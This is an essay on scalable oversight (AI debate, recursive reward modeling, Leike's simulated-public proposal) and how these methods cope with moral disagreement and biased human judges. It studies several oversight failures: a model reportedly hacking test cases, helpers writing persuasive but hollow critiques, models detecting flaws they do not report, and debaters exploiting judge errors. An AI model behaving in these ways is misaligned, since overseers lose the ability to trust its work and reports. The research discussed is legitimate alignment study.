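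Irving and Askell also described informal debates between people about theoretical computer science, with laypeople as judges. In one, the judge misunderstood the question and picked the liar, and the honest debater never noticed the mistake. They let the judge ask questions in the next debate. Askell said that people seemed to move toward the truth in such debates, but that there wasn't enough data to be sure.

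### Testing values when only part of the answer is known

To test debate, researchers need to know the right answer, which is a problem for moral questions. Irving and Askell proposed using questions where people are confident about one part of the answer. People may not know whether an applicant deserves an interview, but most agree that the decision shouldn't depend on the applicant's name. Researchers could give judges identical résumés with different names, add a few steps of debate, and see whether the gap in the judges' ratings shrinks or grows. Irving said that debate would fail the test if a winning debater could subtly use a black-sounding name to make the résumé look bad.

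The other approach uses experts who agree on an answer. A coin toss decides which of them has to argue for the opposite answer, and a layperson judges the debate. The experts could come from ethics as well as science or law. Their agreement is only an approximate guide to the truth.

In either case, the researchers would have to find or train debaters who are good at winning. If amateurs lie badly, honesty may win for reasons that wouldn't apply to a capable AI. Irving and Askell acknowledged that judges in the résumé test might also behave better than usual because they would know they were in an experiment, unlike the employers in Bertrand and Mullainathan's study. And because the test relies on a moral point that most people already accept, a good result would show that debate helps people live up to a shared standard, but would be much weaker evidence about questions where the standard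 itself is in dispute.

### Experiments on contested facts

Later experiments have mostly tested factual questions. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) summarized the results up to 2024. Debate had improved accuracy when the debaters had information that the judge lacked, but hadn't done so when the judge knew as much or nearly as much. That is discouraging for ethics, since people who have the same facts often still disagree about what is right.

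*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment closest to Irving's worry about biased judges. The researchers recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 skeptics, and asked them to judge claims drawn from a set of 121, such as that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. In 448 sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides for three rounds. In another 448, a single copy argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time.

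| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Skeptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate helped both groups by about seven points, though for the skeptics its lead over the single adviser wasn't statistically significant. So strong prior beliefs didn't stop people from learning from a debate, but they did seem to make it harder. Among judges who started with a wrong answer, 61.5 percent of the least confident switched to the right one after a debate, compared with 33.3 percent of the most confident.

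One remedy under study is to give more weight to raters who express more confidence. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, includes this question in its published list of research problems inspired by Irving and Askell's paper. In Rahman and colleagues' debates, however, the judges who started out least confident were right 76.7 percent of the time at the end, compared with 70.7 percent for those who started out most confident.

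Experts had checked all of these claims against scientific articles. Rahman and colleagues tested whether people can revise politically charged beliefs about facts. They didn't ask whether a government should require masks, which depends on how much freedom people should give up to protect others.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, found less benefit from a simpler format. In a preliminary experiment, 192 people answered difficult questions about law, surgery and an invented language with help from an AI model. The model alone was right 75 percent of the time. People who consulted it were right 69 percent of the time, and people who also read one argument for each answer were right 73 percent of the time, which wasn't significantly different from the model alone. In the main experiment, which didn't use debate, people became more confident in the AI's answers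 after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues didn't test multi-round debates, so their results don't contradict Rahman and colleagues', but they show that letting people check facts may not be enough to correct a bias.

### Debate without value judgments

By 2025 Irving was working at UK AISI on a narrower use of debate. He, Buhl and colleagues outlined a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use) for an AI that does research inside an AI company. They planned to train the AI through debate to give honest answers, and they explicitly excluded questions that involve value judgments. They wanted questions on which people have less systematic bias, and thought that moral and emotional biases would matter less in AI research.

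Even so, they expected getting good human judgment to be one of the hardest parts. Random mistakes should cancel out over many debates, but systematic ones don't. One idea was to let debaters block the kinds of claims that people tend to get wrong. For moral questions, someone would first have to decide which claims people tend to get wrong.

A UK AISI post, *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, works out a partial fix. Suppose the judge is wrong on at most 1 percent of questions, but nobody knows which. The rules could let Bob overturn the judge's answers on up to 1 percent of questions, so that Alice wins only if her case survives whichever answers he overturns. But debaters might steer toward the questions the judge gets wrong, so a judge who is wrong on 1 percent of ordinary questions could be wrong on most of the questions that decide a debate.

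A commenter asked how anyone could measure the error rate without known answers. The reply was that larger teams with more expertise and time can sometimes give better answers, which could be used to estimate it. On a moral question, however, the larger team may share the judge's bias, and comparing their answers would then not reveal the error.

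## Recursive reward modeling and the questions left for later

In recursive reward modeling, the user judges a piece of work, such as a novel or a computer chip design, with AI systems as assistants, rather than judging an argument as in debate. Leike and colleagues number the agents A(1), A(2) and so on. The user rates the work of A(1) without help. At every later step k, A(k−1) helps the user rate the work of A(k), which has a harder task. The helper might summarize that work, supply background information or solve a small part of the problem.

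In the discussion under Vika's post, Leike gave the example of a helper that names the biggest weakness in a plan. The user decides whether it really is a weakness and rates the plan accordingly. This resembles debate, but it also works for agents that act in the world and don't just produce text.

The procedure rests on two assumptions. The first is that an AI system can learn what the user wants accurately enough. Leike and colleagues point out that most people learn what others want, and that machine learning has handled other fuzzy concepts, such as what makes a picture look like a cat, given enough labeled examples. The second is that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate a result than to produce it. They admit that this can fail for yes-or-no questions, but argue that evaluation is easier again if the user also asks for an explanation, because explanations are usually easier to check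 than to come up with. That argument is convincing in mathematics, where a sound proof of "yes" rules out "no", but less so when a city has to choose between two transit lines, because there may be good explanations for both answers and it is hard to weigh them against each other.

### Judging a novel

One example from Leike and colleagues is an agent that writes a fantasy novel. To rate a draft without help, the user would have to read the whole book. Helper agents can instead summarize the plot, check spelling and grammar, describe how the characters develop, and assess how well the prose flows. Each task covers one aspect of the book and requires much less writing than the novel, and most educated people could do it.

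The helpers take over some of the judging as well as the reading. Nearly everyone accepts the same standard for spelling, but whether prose flows is a matter of taste, so the helper that assesses flow has to learn the user's taste from earlier ratings. The user still chooses the aspects, weights them, and combines the reports into one rating. Suppose one draft has smooth prose and a tidy plot, while another is clumsy in places but has a heroine whom readers would remember for years. If the report on the characters only lists what happens to them, a user who reads only the reports may well prefer the first draft.

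Leike and colleagues warn that the list of aspects has to be complete, because the new agent might optimize a neglected aspect in an arbitrary direction. If the user forgets about originality, for example, an agent that retells a famous novel with new names could get top marks for plot, grammar, characters and prose, and training would reinforce the copying. Something similar happens with real systems. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike writes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, "loves hacking test cases", which means getting code to pass its tests without doing the job the tests were meant to check.

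As remedies, Leike and colleagues suggested having one agent propose the list of aspects and another point out what is missing, or having the user base the feedback on later real-world outcomes. For a novel that might mean sales, but rating novels by sales is another choice about what makes a novel good. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019), Leike said he expected human experts to write these lists at first. He thought this would cover many tasks that need three to five levels of helpers, and that agents would take over only in the far future.

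With each level, the user does a smaller share of the evaluation and leaves more of the details to systems that have earned trust. That may be fine for a chip, but the details are much of what a reader cares about in a novel.

### Errors that build up, and questions with no ground

Because each agent helps to train the next, its mistakes can spread. Leike and colleagues left open whether small errors would grow from level to level or could be corrected during training, for instance by using several agents or by training some to look for mistakes. If the errors stay small enough, one can argue, as in a proof by induction, that all the agents are aligned because the first is aligned and each aligned agent helps to produce another.

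If each level got wrong 5 percent of the ratings the previous level got right, and no level corrected earlier errors, about 77 percent would still be correct after five levels. Errors of taste could be worse, because they may all be biased in the same direction. If the helper that evaluates prose slightly favors short sentences, the next agent will learn to write short sentences throughout.

In the Future of Life Institute interview, Leike said that his team hadn't done much work on how errors accumulate and that the recursive part of the method was still only an idea. He said a good test needed a task that was too hard for people to evaluate directly but easy enough for the AI systems of the time. For example, an amateur could judge chess positions with a helper that colors the threatened squares, but Leike thought there were easier ways to study the errors.

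By July 2023 Leike was co-leading an OpenAI team working on the alignment of superintelligent AI. In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, host Daniel Filan asked whether helpers might learn to write criticism that only sounds good, so that the user and the helper would then train the next helper to sound even better. Leike called this a valid concern and one of the key questions about such methods. He proposed planting a subtle flaw in a good answer and measuring how often people find it with a helper's assistance. Researchers can also train a model to tell the flawed version from the original, and compare how often it succeeds with how often it mentions the flaw when asked for a critique. A large gap would mean that the model can detect problems it doesn't report.

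These tests require someone to be confident that the altered version is worse, but not to know the perfect answer. That is easy when the change is a bug in a program and manageable when it is a contradiction in a novel's plot, but whether a sadder ending makes the novel worse depends on the reader.

Leike himself doubted that recursive reward modeling would work for ethics. In the 2019 interview he explained that at the bottom of the chain there has to be a level where a person can look at the work and give feedback. A chip design, for example, leads down to questions about speed and heat. He said the method was "probably not very well suited" to tasks that are hard to ground in this way, and he thought moral philosophy might be one of them. He could rate a book of moral philosophy for being new, interesting and intuitively sensible. But to make progress he would have to change his own values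 in the right direction, and he didn't know how to evaluate that.

### The preference payload

The 2018 paper set aside three groups of questions, which Leike and colleagues called the preference payload: whose preferences the agent should follow, how to combine and trade off different users' preferences, and when the agent should disobey. In *Scalable agent alignment*, the slides for a conference talk, Leike (2019) called these questions important but limited the talk to the technical problem of aligning one agent to one user. The 2018 paper claimed that the method is "agnostic to the ethical paradigm" as long as the user can supply enough feedback, although the payload might affect how much feedback is needed.

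Leike and colleagues argue that a suitable reward function exists whenever acceptable behavior is possible. Let H be the set of all acceptable histories of an agent's behavior, and suppose the agent receives a reward every few steps if and only if its history so far belongs to H. An agent that maximizes this reward perfectly will stay within H. They used the argument for behavior that avoids a list of safety problems, but it works equally well if a utilitarian chooses H, or someone who thinks lying is always wrong. In a formal sense, then, engineers don't have to settle ethics before working on the problem of agents exploiting loopholes in their rewards, and people who disagree about ethics can use the same tools.

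The argument doesn't show that a user could teach H to an agent, and here the method is less neutral. The user only has to evaluate outcomes, which is one of the method's attractions. Suppose two agents each get a seller to lower a price by 200 dollars, one by bargaining and the other by lying. A user who cares only about the price can rate the outcomes, but one who objects to lying has to know how each agent got the discount. A helper could report any lies, provided that honesty is on the list of aspects. The restriction to one user also excludes the view that a decision is fair only if everyone affected had a say, because one person's ratings can't give everyone a say.

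The method also assumes that the user's ratings are a good guide to what the user wants. Wei Dai objected to this in the discussion under Vika's post in November 2018. He wrote that we only know people to be safe in a narrow range of situations, and that a very intelligent AI that heavily changes the user's surroundings in pursuit of its rewards could quickly take the user outside that range. Dai had found no mention of this problem in the paper, including in the section on how agents exploit faulty rewards.

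Leike agreed that it was "an obviously important problem". He wrote that the people who give feedback have to be reliable, or at least notice when their judgment isn't and use some fallback or ask for more help. DeepMind was thinking about this, but it was outside the scope of the paper, which concentrated on what his team considered the hardest technical aspect of alignment.

Dai didn't think the problem divided that way. He asked Leike to imagine that the user is an AI with a partly learned set of goals. In familiar situations its goals make sense, and elsewhere they are a mixture of "I don't know" and random guesses. A naive definition implies that a second AI is aligned with this user even if it pursues these goals until it reaches a situation where they are random, and Dai expected many people to find that unacceptable. He concluded that even defining alignment with a single user is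 hard without understanding how people are unsafe.

This is a serious difficulty for the claim of neutrality because more feedback doesn't solve it. A reader's taste in novels comes from books that people have written. After a thousand novels tuned to her ratings, she might be reading kinds of story about which she has no settled opinion, but she would still rate each one, and the reward model would learn from her ratings. Dai did offer Leike the defense that researchers couldn't yet align an agent even with a user they assumed to be safe, so the easier problem might be good practice. The exchange ended with Dai asking only that researchers say what would remain unsolved, so that alignment wouldn't look easier than it is.

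### Reflect first or vote first

In his Future of Life Institute interview, Irving discussed two ways to combine the views of many people. One is to find out what each person would think after full reflection and then hold a vote. The other is to hold a debate and let everyone vote on who won. Irving saw problems with both. Reflection might lead some people to terrible conclusions, so the first approach could be disastrous with the wrong person. With the second, a group can contradict itself even though none of its members does.

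Suppose three residents of a city vote on two statements. A is "The isolated districts need better transit", and B is "A rail line would serve them better than more buses".

| Resident | A | B | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | No, 2 to 1 |

Each resident is consistent, but the majority accepts A, accepts B and rejects "A and B". If the city should build the line only when both statements are true, the result depends on whether the residents vote on A and B separately or on "A and B" together. A debater who wanted the line would ask for separate votes, and an opponent would ask for a single vote.

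Irving called the result of voting before reflection "sort of an odd philosophical concept". In the example, the reflection would have to start from a set of views that none of the three residents holds. But letting everyone reflect first doesn't remove the paradox, since Ana, Ben and Carla might still disagree in this way after years of thought. Irving expected a solution to combine the two orders, though he didn't know how. He thought the solution would involve policy as much as technical research.

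### Is it safe to wait?

Irving hoped to avoid choosing a procedure for the hardest questions soon. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, he and Askell had defended inaction as a fallback, arguing that it "matches the default scenario of not having any powerful AI system". In the interview, Irving suggested that people first get through the period in which AI might do something malicious, and then take their time over the long-term future and disputes in metaethics. He acknowledged that this plan assumes choosing a direction for civilization isn't like steering a car without brakes. He called this "a very strong assumption about the world", but believed it was true.

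Waiting also helps prevent value lock-in, in which people fix their present values so firmly that nobody can revise them later. Reflective equilibrium was Irving's own standard for a right answer, but he said he wouldn't trust it if it concluded that we should lock in our values now because they are great.

Lucas Perry, the interviewer, objected that waiting is safe only if coordination succeeds and people have no incentive to go ahead with whatever they think best. Irving agreed. The objection undermines the comparison with a world without powerful AI, because if one company's system leaves a question open and a competitor's system acts on an answer to it, the competitor has decided the question for everyone.

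Many smaller questions can't wait either. A chatbot has to respond somehow when a user asks about abortion, and some people will think that even a refusal is the wrong response.

### Leike's simulated public

Leike returned to the preference payload in March 2023. Leike (2023), in *A proposal for importing society's values*, distinguished between aligning an AI with one person's preferences and aligning it with a group's. Everyone wants an assistant that suits them, but someone also has to decide what all users may do with it and how it behaves by default. He wrote that technology companies were mostly making these decisions on their own, and that without a better process commercial incentives might settle them. Speaking for himself and not for OpenAI, he proposed four steps:

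1. Collect questions about values, such as whether a chatbot should refuse to tell a racist joke.
2. Pay people from varied backgrounds to discuss them, with AI assistants to explain the facts, and record the discussions.
3. Train a language model to imitate each participant, given a page or two about that person's life and convictions.
4. Have the model simulate a discussion of a new question among people with many different backgrounds, and combine their views into an answer.

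Leike modeled this on deliberative democracy, in which a randomly chosen group of citizens studies a question before deciding it. He wanted real people to keep making the important decisions. But a reasonably representative citizens' group can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and AI systems face millions of smaller questions. He imagined a button in ChatGPT for objecting to an answer. Pressing it would start a simulated discussion, which the user could read or join. If the outcome went against ChatGPT's answer, the user could send the case to human reviewers.

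The proposal extends the division of labor in recursive reward modeling. AI does as much of the research and analysis as possible, so that people can concentrate on their values. Participants discuss the question first and then combine their views, which is one of the two orders Irving described. Leike considered letting them talk until they reach a compromise, holding an ordinary ranked vote, or using quadratic voting, which gives minorities more influence on issues they feel especially strongly about. Vote trading is hard to prevent in real quadratic voting, but a simulation can rule it out. He warned that a bad method of combining views could ruin the whole process, and suggested running several methods to see whether the answer changes.

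Leike himself listed other weaknesses. Most people would never take part, the simulated participants might repeat stereotypes, and it would be unclear who was responsible for a bad decision. Simulating someone changing their mind was also technically difficult. He intended the system to represent people's present values, so when those changed, someone would have to record new discussions. This makes lock-in less likely, but as he noted, it also limits moral progress to human speed.

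For the longer term, Leike suggested replacing each simulated participant with an AI that is much smarter than the person it represents but closely aligned with them. Aligning AI with society would then mean aligning one AI with one person, many times over. Dai had warned that this problem is hard even to define without understanding how people are unsafe, and Leike ran into a related difficulty. He wanted to make the simulated people better at deliberating without changing their values, but he observed that people's values tend to change when they get more education and learn to think more critically. Someone would still have to decide which changes count as improvements.

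Leike saw a first step in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, by Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues at DeepMind. As he described it, they collected preferences from different demographic groups, trained a language model on them, and combined the results using several formulas for social welfare.

Leike now leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic. In the subtitle of his January 2026 post *Alignment is not solved*, he adds that it "increasingly looks solvable". In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, he argues that developers can improve their safeguards step by step as their models improve. This approach works best for failures that people recognize after the fact, such as a program that passes its tests and then doesn't run. A mistake about values is harder to correct this way if the people checking the system make the same mistake.
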